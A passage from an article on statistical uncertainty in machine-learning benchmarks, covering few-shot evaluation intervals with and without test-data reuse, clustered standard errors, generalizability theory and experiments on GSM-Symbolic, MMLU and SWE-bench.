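| CUB (birds) | 1,770 | 96.85 ± 0.28 | 97.24 ± 1.88 |
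| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 13,180 | 90.55 ± 0.49 | 91.04 ± 0.89 |
| Fungi | 13,463 | 70.86 ± 0.88 | 74.78 ± 1.89 |
| Traffic Signs | 39,252 | 82.99 ± 0.87 | 77.02 ± 0.92 |
| MSCOCO (everyday objects) | 151,545 | 72.27 ± 0.78 | 67.97 ± 0.63 |
| Quickdraw (drawings) | 7,710,295 | 75.79 ± 0.66 | 75.54 ± 0.36 |

The margins with reuse hardly depend on dataset size. Quickdraw has about 9,000 times as many images as DTD, yet its margin is wider, because both margins come from 600 tasks and differ only in the spread of the task scores. The margins without reuse shrink as the datasets grow, as one would expect of margins that apply to new data.

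On MSCOCO and Quickdraw, the interval without reuse is the narrower one. A closed interval should never be wider than an open one for the same estimate, since the open one also accounts for the choice of images. The order flips because the two columns use different numbers of tasks. At 100 images per task, 600 tasks take 60,000 images, so without reuse a smaller dataset yields fewer than 600 tasks and a larger one can yield more. The flip occurs between Traffic Signs and MSCOCO, as expected from the sizes of the datasets.

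On Quickdraw, 600 tasks use less than 1% of the images, so hardly any image appears twice. The standard interval is then effectively an open one, and Lafargue and colleagues accept that it may be a fair approximation on such large datasets. The ±0.36 interval is narrower only because it comes from more tasks, about 2,000 given that 0.66 × √(600/2,000) = 0.36. The experiment probably stopped before using all 7.7 million images, which would have allowed about 77,000 tasks and a margin of about ±0.06.

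In the paper's table, the open intervals are on average about four times wider than the closed ones. The paper's text has this reversed, with the closed intervals 3.8 times larger on average, which must be a slip. The average isn't very informative, because the ratio ranges from 0.5 on Quickdraw to 11 on DTD, so the average depends on which datasets are included.

### Is ±4.50 the right margin for DTD?

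The open margin of ±4.50 belongs to an average of at most eight tasks. If both samplers give each class the same weight, the eight-task average for a fixed dataset varies around E[A | D], depending on how the images are split into tasks. Its variance is therefore the floor plus the variance from that split, while the 600-task average has a variance close to the floor. So the population margin for the 600-task score of 79.59% should lie between 0.52 and roughly 4.50 points.

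An evaluator can keep the average over many tasks and estimate its population margin separately, for example by resampling images. This avoids an interval that is too narrow without discarding 592 tasks.

The ±4.50 interval may also be too narrow, because the no-reuse sampler still reuses classes. DTD has 120 photographs per class, so its 840 test images cover only seven classes, and any two five-class tasks must share at least three. Lafargue and colleagues treat the classes as independent draws from an underlying distribution, but an unusually easy class will raise the score in most of the eight tasks.

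Let v be the variance in accuracy between classes. The choice of seven classes contributes v/7, or about 0.14v, to the variance of the average. The interval is calculated from the spread between eight tasks, each with five of the same seven classes, which reflects only (v/5) × (1 − 5/7)/8, or about 0.007v. The interval therefore includes about a twentieth of the variance from the choice of classes. It is a reasonably good guide to accuracy on new photographs of these seven textures, but a poor guide to accuracy on other textures.

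That matters because few-shot systems are supposed to handle new classes. Setlur, Li and Smith point out in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* that most few-shot benchmarks test on classes that don't appear in training. Omniglot comes closer to supporting a claim about new classes because no two tasks share a character. It has only 20 drawings of each character, and a task needs all 20.

### How many conclusions changed

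Two networks and three adaptation methods make six systems, which gives 15 pairs on each dataset and 135 comparisons in all. Lafargue and colleagues called a comparison conclusive if the two systems' intervals didn't overlap. Without reuse, 57 comparisons were conclusive. They then compared each pair of systems on the same non-overlapping tasks, which removed much of the variation caused by differences in task difficulty. (On Traffic Signs, the task scores of two systems had a correlation of 0.675.) Pairing raised the number of conclusive comparisons to 94.

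The increase probably isn't all due to pairing. Requiring two intervals not to overlap is stricter than testing the difference between the scores. If both margins are 4 points, the scores must be 8 points apart to avoid overlap, but the margin of the difference is only 4 × √2, or 5.7 points, even when the scores come from unrelated tasks. Some of the extra 37 comparisons might have become conclusive just from switching to a test of the difference.

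With the test data reused, 114 comparisons were conclusive. Of these, 27 became inconclusive without reuse and conclusive again with a paired test. In another 12, the paired test didn't confirm the difference.

These counts are slightly inconsistent. If the paired test failed to confirm only 12 of the 114 standard conclusions, it must have been conclusive at least 102 times, but the reported total is 94. If all the counts refer to the same 135 comparisons, at least 20 of the 114 lacked confirmation. So 12 is better read as a minimum, and the unconfirmed share may be nearer a sixth than a tenth.

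Most of the standard conclusions still held. If two systems tend to fail on the same images, the floor affects both scores similarly, so it matters less for the difference between them than for either score. The closed interval is therefore more misleading about how well a system performs than about which of two performs better.

Fine-tuning takes far more computing time than the other two methods because it updates the whole network for every task. In 36 paired comparisons with those methods, where both sides used the same network, fine-tuning was significantly better in 4 and significantly worse in 14. Lafargue and colleagues conclude that it isn't worth the extra computing time, though they add that the result depends on the chosen settings.

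### The reversal on Traffic Signs

In one comparison, on Traffic Signs, DINO with fine-tuning was significantly better than CLIP with nearest class centroid when test data were reused, but significantly worse in the paired test without reuse. Lafargue and colleagues infer that a method can be more accurate on a particular dataset but less accurate across the distribution from which it came. If so, this result clearly shows the difference between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy.

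The tasks without reuse come from the same 39,252 images as the tasks with reuse, so neither analysis included traffic signs from outside the dataset. An open interval should be wider than a closed one and have roughly the same centre, and the added width can make a result inconclusive but can't reverse it.

The centres did move, and for CLIP with logistic regression the average fell from 82.99% to 77.02%, a drop of about six times the margin of either estimate. The way the published algorithms choose classes may explain this. The standard sampler puts all the images back, so every class appears equally often. The no-reuse sampler picks at random from the classes that still have enough images, so small classes drop out and large ones keep appearing.

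This effect can be strong. Suppose a dataset has ten classes, five with 200 images each and five with 1,000 each. A task takes 20 images from each of five classes, so a small class can appear in at most 10 tasks and a large one in at most 50. After about 20 tasks, the small classes have run out, and the remaining 40 or so tasks all use the same five large classes. If accuracy is 85% on mixed tasks and 70% on tasks with only the large classes, the standard sampler gives 85% and the no-reuse sampler gives 75%, with the same images and system.

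This explanation is an inference from the algorithms and is untested in the paper and its code notes, but the results on other datasets fit it well. Omniglot has the same number of drawings of every character, and its averages with and without reuse agree to within 0.8 points for all four systems in the table. Quickdraw's agree to within 0.5 points, as expected if the sampler stopped long before any class ran out. The averages on MSCOCO and Fungi, where class sizes are uneven, moved by about 4 to 5 points. On the four smallest datasets, the margins without reuse are too wide for the comparison to be of much use. According to the notes that Lafargue and colleagues published with the code, the two sets of results come from different versions of it, so some other difference could also contribute.

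The change of weights also seems to hurt DINO more than CLIP. With logistic regression on Traffic Signs, DINO was 0.6 points ahead of CLIP under reuse and 1.4 behind without it. With fine-tuning, DINO was 0.6 points ahead under reuse and 1.8 behind without it. If DINO is relatively weak on the most common signs, that would be enough to explain the reversal.

On this reading, the reversal shows that the winner depends on whether common signs count for more than rare ones, and it doesn't separate the dataset from the population. Either weighting could be right. A car meets common signs more often, while a researcher who wants to know how well a method learns an arbitrary new sign may prefer to count all signs equally. The evaluator has to choose the weighting before either kind of interval has a clear meaning. A fairly simple way to check this reading would be to cut every class down to the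 same number of images and run the no-reuse sampler again.

Some of the other unconfirmed comparisons could have the same cause. The main finding about width doesn't depend on this cause, because the gap is largest on DTD, where the classes are all the same size.

### Larger tasks or more tasks?

Without reuse, images are scarce and the evaluator has to decide how to divide them up. Let M be the number of images, w the number of classes per task, s the number of examples per class and q the number of queries per class. The dataset then yields about

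T = M / ( w(s + q) )

tasks. The variance of one task's score has the form a + b/q. The a comes from the luck of the examples and the classes, which extra queries don't reduce, and b/q comes from the luck of the queries. Dividing by T gives

Var(Ā) = (w/M) × (s + q)(a + b/q) = (w/M) × (aq + bs/q + as + b).

With few queries per task, the term bs/q is large because the evaluator uses most of the images as examples that don't count towards the score. With many queries, aq is large because there are few tasks, and each depends on one set of examples, which may be lucky or unlucky. The sum of the two terms is smallest at q* = √(bs/a), which doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

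In experiments on real images, Lafargue and colleagues found that the best number of queries per class was about 1 with one example per class, 5 with five examples and 7 with ten, all below the usual 15. The gain from using fewer queries is modest. If the best number with five examples is exactly 5, then b = 5a, and the formula implies that 5 queries give an interval 13% narrower than 15 do. In the paired comparisons, optimising the number of queries raised the number of conclusive results from 94 to 97.

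In simulations with 20 or more examples per class, the variance was lowest with a single large task, which is an ordinary test with one training set and one test set. With only one task, there is no spread between tasks, so the evaluator has to compute the margin from the spread across images.

### What few-shot papers have done since

The standard interval is still in use. *DVLA-RL++* (2026) tests on 2,000 episodes per setting and lists margins of 0.15 to 0.30 points for its predecessor on pictures of birds, cars and dogs. It takes its competitors' results from their original reports, so a reader can't compare the systems task by task.

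Luo and colleagues draw 600 tasks from each of ten datasets and advise researchers to sample more tasks until the interval is "small enough". This solves the problem of relying on one to three tasks, but it doesn't lower the floor that a fixed dataset sets on the uncertainty, and it gives researchers no clear point at which to stop sampling. Luo also led the 2023 comparison that Lafargue and colleagues started from, but the new paper doesn't cite Lafargue and colleagues' criticism.

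Luo and colleagues compared two ways of adapting a network over 6,000 paired tasks. Full fine-tuning scored 0.85 points lower than LoRA, which uses less compute and trains a small number of added parameters. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good, was 9 × 10⁻⁷. Luo and colleagues sensibly call the difference negligible in practice. But the calculation treats the tasks as independent, when they come from only ten datasets and can share images, so the tiny p-value is mostly evidence that the difference is real on these images. Even with the tasks treated as independent, the difference wasn't significant on six of the ten datasets.

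Testing methods on identical tasks seems easier to adopt than giving up the reuse of test data. *RepICL* (2026) draws 1,000 evaluation episodes for each task once and uses them for every method. *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge* (2026) compares two versions of a system on 800 or 400 identical episodes, with the same examples, queries and random numbers. In both designs, no method can score higher because it drew easier tasks. The measured differences still describe only the datasets used, and an interval over the episodes would still be closed.

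In *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, Karania and Maul (2026) reuse test data but label their intervals accurately. They trained a classifier five times with different random seeds, tested each version on the same 1,500 episodes per dataset, and computed their intervals from the spread across the five training runs. They describe these intervals as conditional on the fixed set of episodes and say that "they do not include uncertainty from drawing a new target benchmark". They call intervals computed across episodes "descriptive only". With five examples per class, 1,500 episodes use each of EuroSAT's 27,000 images five to six times on average, which is much less reuse than on DTD, but EuroSAT has only ten classes.

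Someone with one small set of labelled pictures can't tell from either a closed or an open interval for the average how well a system will work for them. With a standard deviation of 6.5 points between tasks, as on DTD, accuracy on about 95% of tasks is within 13 points of the average. A user can't easily find out where their own task falls. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2023) tested methods for estimating accuracy from the few labelled examples in a single task. For most combinations of learning algorithm and evaluation method, the estimate was more than 10 points off on more than half of the tasks.

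Resampling can provide a population interval for the average itself even when the same test data is reused. *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026) tests systems with five random seeds on the same 120 images, and resamples images and seeds as two separate sources of variation. Treating the results as if they came from 600 separate images would have narrowed the intervals by a median factor of 2.0.

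## What population do the test questions stand for?

A population interval requires a population. To study the skill behind the answers, Miller supposes that the questions in a test "were drawn at random from a (hypothetical, infinite, unseen) super-population".

The formulas depend on every part of this assumption. If the draws are random, the average score doesn't systematically over- or underestimate generalised accuracy. If they are also independent, the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of questions. If the population is infinite, no dataset contains a noticeable share of it.

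### Benchmark questions are not random draws

People build real benchmarks by writing or collecting questions and then filtering them. Experts wrote the questions in GPQA, and its Diamond subset keeps the ones that other experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 Python code repositories, and SWE-bench Verified keeps 500 that human reviewers judged to be fair. Nobody drew the GPQA Diamond questions at random from a larger set, so the only larger population they could stand for is the questions that the same people might have written and kept.

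Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, object to this kind of inference in research on crime and punishment. In their example, a researcher wants to know how many women in a shelter for victims of domestic abuse would like a restraining order. They consider three ways to think about uncertainty, each with a counterpart in benchmarking.

- The researcher can treat the current residents as the whole population. There is then no sampling uncertainty, and no conclusion about anybody else. This corresponds to benchmark accuracy.
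- The researcher can name a real population, such as the residents of all shelters in the area over the past year, and treat the data as if they were a random sample from it. For SWE-bench, the population might be all bug fixes on GitHub in a certain period. The trouble is that shelters don't admit women at random. Admissions vary with the season, and staff who have had a difficult experience may turn away similar women later.
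- The researcher can imagine all the residents whom the same social processes could have produced. Miller's super-population is of this kind. Berk and Freedman call the definition circular, because the population is simply whatever would make the data a random sample. They add that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary".

The objection affects the standard error, because data that weren't randomly sampled can be dependent. Berk and Freedman simulate a probation officer who cites people for violations. After a citation, the chance of citing the next person is 50%, and otherwise it is 10%. If 17 of 100 people receive citations, the usual formula gives a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, but the correct figure is 5.8. In another version, the officer compares each person with one of the previous four cases. The correct standard error is then 6.2 points, yet the correlation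 between neighbouring cases is only about 0.12, so a researcher would probably not notice the dependence. Question writers could create similar patterns, for example by writing several variations on an idea that reviewers liked.

Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance*, applies the same objection to linguists who study large collections of text. Koplenig argues that these collections don't meet the assumptions needed for inferences about a language, and that linguists should therefore stop using significance tests on them.

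Berk and Freedman recommend real random sampling where possible, and repeating the study otherwise. A company with a log of 100,000 customer requests, for example, can have a computer pick 500 at random. The population interval then describes the whole log, which is a real population, though it doesn't cover next year's requests. Most public benchmarks have no such log to sample from.

### Exchangeability

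One reply is that the interval can rest on exchangeability, a weaker assumption than random sampling from an infinite population. Scores are exchangeable if every way of rearranging them among the items is equally probable. Suppose the image classifier that labelled 850 of 1,000 pictures correctly is tested on another 1,000 pictures collected by the same procedure. If all 2,000 scores are exchangeable, every split into two halves was equally likely to be the split into old and new.

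That is enough to work out how far apart the two scores are likely to be. If about 85% of all 2,000 labels are correct, the difference between two random halves has a standard deviation of

√(0.85 × 0.15 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.016,

which gives a margin of 3.1 points. This is the familiar 2.2 points multiplied by √2, because both scores vary. No infinite population enters the calculation, only 1,000 old pictures and 1,000 new ones.

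The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that if an unlimited sequence of right-or-wrong results is exchangeable, it behaves exactly as if each result were an independent draw with the same unknown success rate. Miller's super-population is then a convenient way to express a judgement that new items would be interchangeable with old ones, and nobody has to believe that it exists.

This answers the charge of circularity better than it answers the rest of the objection. Berk and Freedman concede in a footnote that somewhat weaker assumptions may be enough for some purposes, but maintain that the outlines of the problem stay the same. Exchangeability is still a factual claim about how the items came about, and it fails if the collectors took the easiest pictures first or if 20 questions share a passage. Its advantage over a claim about an unseen infinite population is that it refers to items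 somebody could actually collect, so it can be found to be wrong.

### A universe that the researcher declares

Researchers in educational testing instead answer this question with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). Robert Brennan later wrote a standard textbook on it. A test score depends on conditions such as the questions, the day and the person marking, which the theory calls facets. For each facet, the researcher states which other conditions would have been acceptable substitutes. Together, the acceptable conditions form the "universe of generalization". A test-taker's expected score over that universe is the "universe score", which corresponds to a model's generalised accuracy.

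A facet can be random or fixed. It is random if the conditions in the study stand for others, and fixed if the researcher cares only about those conditions. Suppose a test has a subject areas with b questions in each. Let σ_A² be the variance of the true averages of the subject areas, and σ_Q² the variance between questions in the same area. If both facets are random, the variance of the overall score is

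σ_A²/a + σ_Q²/(ab).

If the subject areas are fixed and only the questions are random, the first term disappears. The data and the score are the same in both cases, so the correct standard error depends only on whether the researcher declares the subject areas fixed or random.

Declaring a universe of questions makes a claim precise, but it doesn't make the test items representative of that universe. GPQA-Diamond's developers, for example, removed questions that most non-experts could answer. If a researcher declares that the benchmark stands for all graduate-level science questions, average accuracy over that universe would probably differ from average accuracy on the benchmark, and the standard error doesn't account for this difference. A narrower universe is usually easier to defend, such as the further questions that the same writers would have produced under the same instructions and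 filters. The population interval is then a reasonable approximation if the writers worked fairly independently of one another, though it supports a more modest claim.

### Clark and the words in the experiment

Psychologists have argued about the same issue since 1973, when Herbert Clark published *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In a typical experiment, 20 people might respond to 10 nouns and 10 verbs so that the researcher can test whether they respond faster to verbs. Researchers treated the people as a sample from a larger population but the words as fixed. A significant result then means that other people would probably also respond faster to these verbs than to these nouns, but researchers drew conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. Clark argued, as Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) summarise in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, that words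 have idiosyncrasies just as people do, and that the analysis has to allow for both.

Psychologists would now say that the words should be treated as a random effect. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* gives the example of research on syllogisms, where the researcher usually wants to draw conclusions about all syllogisms, not only those in the study.

Clark proposed a statistic called min-F′. Let F₁ be the squared difference between conditions divided by its variance across people, and F₂ the same squared difference divided by its variance across words. Then

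min-F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂), or equivalently 1/min-F′ = 1/F₁ + 1/F₂.

The second form shows that the statistic adds the two variances, much as the formulas for answer noise and item-sampling noise do. With 20 people and 20 words, a result is significant at the 5% level if F is above roughly 4. If F₁ = 8 and F₂ = 5, both separate tests are significant, but min-F′ is only 3.1. The difference is therefore large compared with either the variation between people or the variation between words alone, but not compared with the two together.

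Many psychologists thought min-F′ was too strict. They had some reason to think so, because the variance across people and the variance across words both include the noise of individual responses, so adding them counts that noise twice. The *Journal of Memory and Language* at one time made it standard to report min-F′, but never required it to be significant. Researchers usually accepted a result if F₁ and F₂ were each significant. Barr and colleagues found that this convention produces too many false positives when effects vary across people and items. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes the same criticism of separate tests in brain imaging.

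Most psycholinguists have since moved to mixed models, which estimate the variation between people and between words together. A mixed model can still go wrong if it allows some people to be slower overall but doesn't allow the difference between nouns and verbs to vary from person to person. In simulations, Barr and colleagues found that such models can have "catastrophically high" rates of false positives. In a comparison of language models, the corresponding mistake would be to allow some questions to be harder than others but not to allow the gap between the language models to vary from question to question.

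Experimenters choose words by hand, so none of these methods makes the words a random sample, but Clark's argument doesn't require one. Anyone who makes a claim about words in general assumes that the chosen words stand for others, and should at least include the variation between words in the error. *The generalizability crisis* extends the argument to tasks and research sites, which few psychologists treat as random even when they clearly intend to generalise over them.

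Readers make the same mistake if they apply a benchmark margin calculated from reruns to new tasks. The reruns correspond to the people, and the tasks to the fixed words.

### The unit of analysis decides the population

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show how much the choice of population matters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from virology to law. They used public data on 15 language models, each tested with 100 prompt wordings. They randomly sampled 100 questions from each subject, which gives 570,000 answers per model.

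They compared every pair of models with a paired t-test, which divides the average difference in score by its standard error. From the results they calculated a rank interval for each model. If three models are significantly better than a given model, it can't rank higher than fourth, and if five are significantly worse, it can't rank lower than tenth. They repeated the analysis with three units:

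- With single answers as units, every model's rank interval contained just one rank.
- With prompt wordings as units, each model contributes 100 averages, one for each wording. The ranking was about as clear as before.
- With subjects as units, each model contributes 57 averages. Some rank intervals now overlapped, and three different models could have been fourth.

The average difference between any two models is the same in all three analyses, and only its standard error changes. To check whether the subject analysis was less certain just because it had fewer units, Neuhof and Benjamini repeated the prompt analysis with 57 wordings. The ranking stayed clear, so the models' relative performance varies more between subjects than between wordings.

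Suppose model A scores 1.0 point higher than model B on this version of MMLU, and the two get different results on 20% of answers. These figures are invented, as are the other standard deviations in the table. The table includes a fourth unit, the question within a fixed set of subjects, which Neuhof and Benjamini used only for individual subjects.

| Unit | Number of units | Standard deviation of differences | 95% margin | What could have been different |
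| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single answer | 570,000 | 45 points | ±0.1 | Everything, independently for each answer |
| Prompt wording | 100 | 2 points | ±0.4 | The wordings |
| Question | 5,700 | 35 points | ±0.9 | The questions within the 57 subjects |
| Subject | 57 | 5 points | ±1.3 | The subjects and their questions |

The lead of 1.0 point is significant for new wordings and for new questions in the same subjects, but not for new subjects. A claim about new subjects and new wordings together has to add both variances, for the reason Clark gave, so its margin would be √(1.3² + 0.4²), or about 1.4 points.

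Neuhof and Benjamini write that the analysis of single answers supports conclusions only about the specific evaluation set. Strictly, its interval is too wide even for that, because only answer noise is left when the questions and wordings are fixed. The margin of ±0.1 would be correct if the data were 570,000 unrelated combinations of subject, question and wording, but nobody has such a population in mind. Very narrow intervals also separate models whose scores are almost equal. When Neuhof and Benjamini asked instead which models were ahead by more than 2 points, the rank intervals overlapped for all three units.

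They also ranked the models within single subjects. With questions as units, they could distinguish several groups of models in clinical knowledge, but almost none in virology. In 27 of the 57 subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models could have been in the top three. Neuhof and Benjamini call these subjects non-informative, but the models may still differ in them, because a difference of several points can easily go undetected with a hundred questions.

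Subjects aren't an obviously better unit than questions. MMLU uses 57 hand-picked subjects, and it is hard to say what wider population of subjects they represent. To compare models on MMLU's own mixture of subjects, a reader can reasonably hold the subjects fixed. Somebody choosing a model for a field that MMLU leaves out needs the wider interval, which treats the subjects as a sample, and has to assume that the new field resembles MMLU's subjects about as much as they resemble one another.

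### Items that share a source

Questions about the same passage aren't exchangeable one by one, because two questions about one passage tend to have more similar scores than two questions about different passages. But the passages may be exchangeable as whole groups. The clustered standard error that Miller recommends uses this weaker assumption. Its square is

(1/n²) × Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )²,

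where s_ic is the score on question i about passage c, and s̄ is the overall average. The calculation adds up the deviations within each passage and then squares the totals. Suppose the overall average is 70% and a model gets all 16 questions about one passage right. Each deviation is 0.3, so the total is 4.8 and its square is 23. Squaring the 16 deviations separately would give a sum of only 1.4. If the scores within a passage were unrelated, positive and negative deviations would mostly cancel and the two methods would agree on average.

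A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose each source has m items, each score has variance σ², and any two scores from the same source have correlation ρ. The sum of the m scores then has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²,

because there are m variances and m(m − 1) covariances. Dividing by mσ², the value for independent items, gives 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect. It is the formula behind the pooled intervals for repeated answers, with questions about a passage in place of answers to a question.

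Miller gives ordinary and clustered standard errors for three benchmarks. The table's last column is a rough estimate of ρ from solving the design effect formula as if all sources were the same size.

| Benchmark | Source | Items per source | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Implied ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP (reading) | Passage | 16 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 0.5 |
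| RACE-H (reading) | Passage | 3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | Question in ten languages | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.3 |

DROP has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. Clustering the questions by passage raises the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. The design effect is therefore (1.34/0.44)², or about 9, so the questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

The way the items are grouped again determines which population the margin of error covers. Grouping the MGSM items by question gives a margin of error for new mathematics questions in the same ten languages. A margin of error for other languages would require grouping the items by language, which gives only ten groups.

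Berk and Freedman are sceptical of adjustments like these, which work only if the assumed form of dependence is right. A clustered standard error accounts only for dependence within the labelled sources. If one person wrote the questions for 50 of the passages and favoured a certain trick, the standard error is still too small.

### When the dataset is much of the population

Miller's population is infinite, but some real ones are small. Suppose a population has N items and the evaluator draws n of them at random without replacement. The population average is a mixture of the average on the tested items, x̄, which is known, and the average on the untested ones, ȳ:

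population average = (n/N) x̄ + (1 − n/N) ȳ.

The error of x̄ as an estimate of the population average is therefore (1 − n/N)(x̄ − ȳ). The tested and untested items are a random split of the population, so the variance of x̄ − ȳ is S²(1/n + 1/(N − n)), where S² is the variance between items. Multiplying by (1 − n/N)² and simplifying gives

variance of the error = (S²/n) × (1 − n/N).

The factor 1 − n/N is the finite-population correction. For the image classifier, the margin is ±2.2 points if the 1,000 pictures come from an archive of ten million, and ±1.6 if they come from an archive of 2,000. If the archive contains only those 1,000 pictures, the factor is zero, which removes the sampling error and leaves the fixed-dataset interval.

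Some populations of test questions are small. Traditional logic, for example, has 256 forms of syllogism. A test that includes every form has no sampling error from the choice of forms, although different wording could still change the scores.

Items often come from sources, and then each stage of the selection needs its own correction. Suppose an evaluator draws t of T sources and V of the N items in each. Ignoring answer noise, the variance of the score is

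(1 − t/T) σ_b²/t + (1 − V/N) σ_w²/(tV),

where σ_b² is the variance between sources and σ_w² the variance within them. If the test includes every source, the first term disappears, because the choice of sources couldn't have been different. If the sources stand for an unlimited number of others, T is infinite and the first term stays at σ_b²/t, however many items the evaluator takes from each source.

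### A hundred problems from ten templates

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of shared sources directly. The study used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school mathematics problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. A small mathematics model answered 20 variants of each of 250 templates, and Qiu repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems from this pool. Some tests used one variant from each of 100 templates, and others used more variants from fewer templates. All had the same mix of difficulty levels. Each row of the table summarises 1,000 tests, and the last two columns give the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the model's score on the full pool.

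| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary interval | Interval from resampling templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was 13.4 to 13.8 points wide in every row. Its width depends on how much scores vary between problems, and they vary about as much across 100 problems from ten templates as across 100 problems from 100 templates. As with the few-shot tasks, an evaluator can't tell from this spread whether the ten templates happen to be easy.

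In Qiu's pilot data, templates typically accounted for about three quarters of the variance between problems (ρ = 0.74), which gives a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7 for ten variants per template. A hundred such problems therefore provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. With a fixed number of templates, going from five variants of each to ten reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

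The ordinary 95% interval was correct for 99% of the tests with 100 templates. It was too wide for conclusions about the pool of 250 templates because each test used 100 of them, and the ordinary formula has no finite-population correction. Its standard error was about 3.4 points, compared with an actual standard deviation of 2.65. The 3.4 figure would be more accurate for conclusions about an unlimited supply of similar templates.

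The same correction explains why concentrating the test on ten templates raised the standard deviation by a factor of 3.5, although the design effect suggests only √7.7, or 2.8. The design effect assumes an infinite population, in which a test of 100 templates would have varied more. To test whether evaluators could predict the increase beforehand, Qiu used pilot data from 15 of the school problems behind the templates to estimate it for the other 85. With the finite-population corrections, the typical prediction was 3.49 and the measured value was 3.52. Predictions from individual pilots were off by up to 16%.

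Templates may not be the right source for every claim. GSM-Symbolic's 250 templates come from 100 school problems, with up to three difficulty versions of each. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new school problems should treat the original problem as the source. Qiu first separated pilot and test data by template, and found that most of the pilot's original problems also appeared in the test data. Separating the data by original problem instead left the results for ordinary accuracy unchanged.

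### Why a handful of sources can't reveal their own variation

Resampling whole templates is the computer equivalent of a clustered standard error. It helped a great deal in Qiu's experiment, but with ten templates its intervals were still correct only 85% of the time. Suppose a test has R sources whose averages have a true variance of σ_b². If the computer redraws R sources with replacement, the variance of the redrawn averages is on average

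(R − 1)/R × σ_b²/R,

so it is too small by a factor of (R − 1)/R. With 50 sources this hardly matters. With two, the estimated variance is half of what it should be, and with one it is zero, because every redraw gives the same test. This is the bias that K/(K − 1) corrects for repeated answers. Qiu's ten templates were spread over three difficulty levels, which left only three or four to resample in each.

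Even with the bias corrected, the estimate is still very noisy. With two sources, it depends only on the difference between their scores. If those scores happen to be similar, the interval will be narrow however much other sources differ.

Qiu found the same failure on SWE-bench Verified, where the sources are code repositories, using the public results of 129 coding systems on all 500 tasks. Qiu drew tests of 40 tasks from varying numbers of repositories and compared them with tests of 40 tasks drawn at random, for which the standard deviation was 7.1 points.

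| Repositories × tasks | Standard deviation relative to random tasks | Correct intervals from resampling repositories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 × 5 | 0.96 | 91% |
| 4 × 10 | 1.10 | 82% |
| 2 × 20 | 1.25 | 53% |
| 1 × 40 | 1.16 | 0% |

Repositories matter much less here than templates do in GSM-Symbolic. For the median system, they accounted for 3.4% of the variance in results, much of it because some repositories have harder tasks. Using eight repositories made the score slightly more stable than choosing tasks at random. Only ten repositories have at least five tasks, so eight of them cover most of the variation between repositories. Forty tasks from two repositories gave a score about as stable as 26 tasks chosen at random.

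Concentrating on a few repositories also lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points. This happened because Qiu gave every eligible repository the same chance of selection, while the full benchmark contains far more tasks from some repositories than from others. Changing the width of the interval cannot correct this shift.

A test with one or two sources can't show how much sources vary, so that information has to come from elsewhere. Qiu estimated ρ from ten randomly chosen systems and widened the ordinary intervals for the other 119 by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). On tests concentrated on few repositories, the widened intervals contained the full-benchmark score 94% to 95% of the time, even with a single repository. Estimating ρ from three earlier systems worked nearly as well as using ten. On GSM-Symbolic, the same method brought the success rate to between 93% and 98%.

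It worked less well for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right. With ten templates, the widened interval was correct only 76% of the time. The value of ρ also differs between systems, so using a value from earlier systems assumes that the new one resembles them.

ρ can be large even when items don't share a source. Qiu divided MATH-500, a set of competition problems, into 35 groups by subject and difficulty, and drew each test from 12 of them. The scores varied much more than expected from the ordinary interval, and roughly as much as expected from the design effect. When every test had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, the extra variation disappeared. The interval should therefore include this variation if the evaluator regards the mix as a matter of chance, but not if they intend to keep it fixed.

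All of Qiu's intervals for SWE-bench refer to the 500 existing tasks, but a user whose code is in another repository is interested in a different population. If an agent solves 70% of the full benchmark, answer noise is the only uncertainty in its score on those 500 tasks, while the margin for new tasks from the same 12 repositories in the same proportions is about ±4 points.

The margin is much wider for new repositories, even though ρ is small. The Django repository supplies 231 of the 500 tasks, and the average task shares its repository with 128 others. With Qiu's median ρ of 0.034, the design effect is roughly 1 + 128 × 0.034, or 5.4, which widens the margin to about ±9 points. For most systems ρ was between 0.007 and 0.073, which would put the margin between ±6 and ±13 points. These margins also assume that 12 well-known open-source Python projects are interchangeable with the user's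 own.

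## Do scores on new test sets fall inside the interval?

Scores on new test sets often fall outside the interval. A population interval accounts for the random sampling of items, but three other things can make a new score differ from the old one. Researchers may have picked the model because it did well on the old items (selection). The model may have trained on those items (contamination). The new items may come from a different population (distribution shift).

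Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the gap between two scores into three terms. Let A be a model's score on the old test set and μ its generalised accuracy over the population behind that set. Let A′ and μ′ be the same quantities for the new test set. Then

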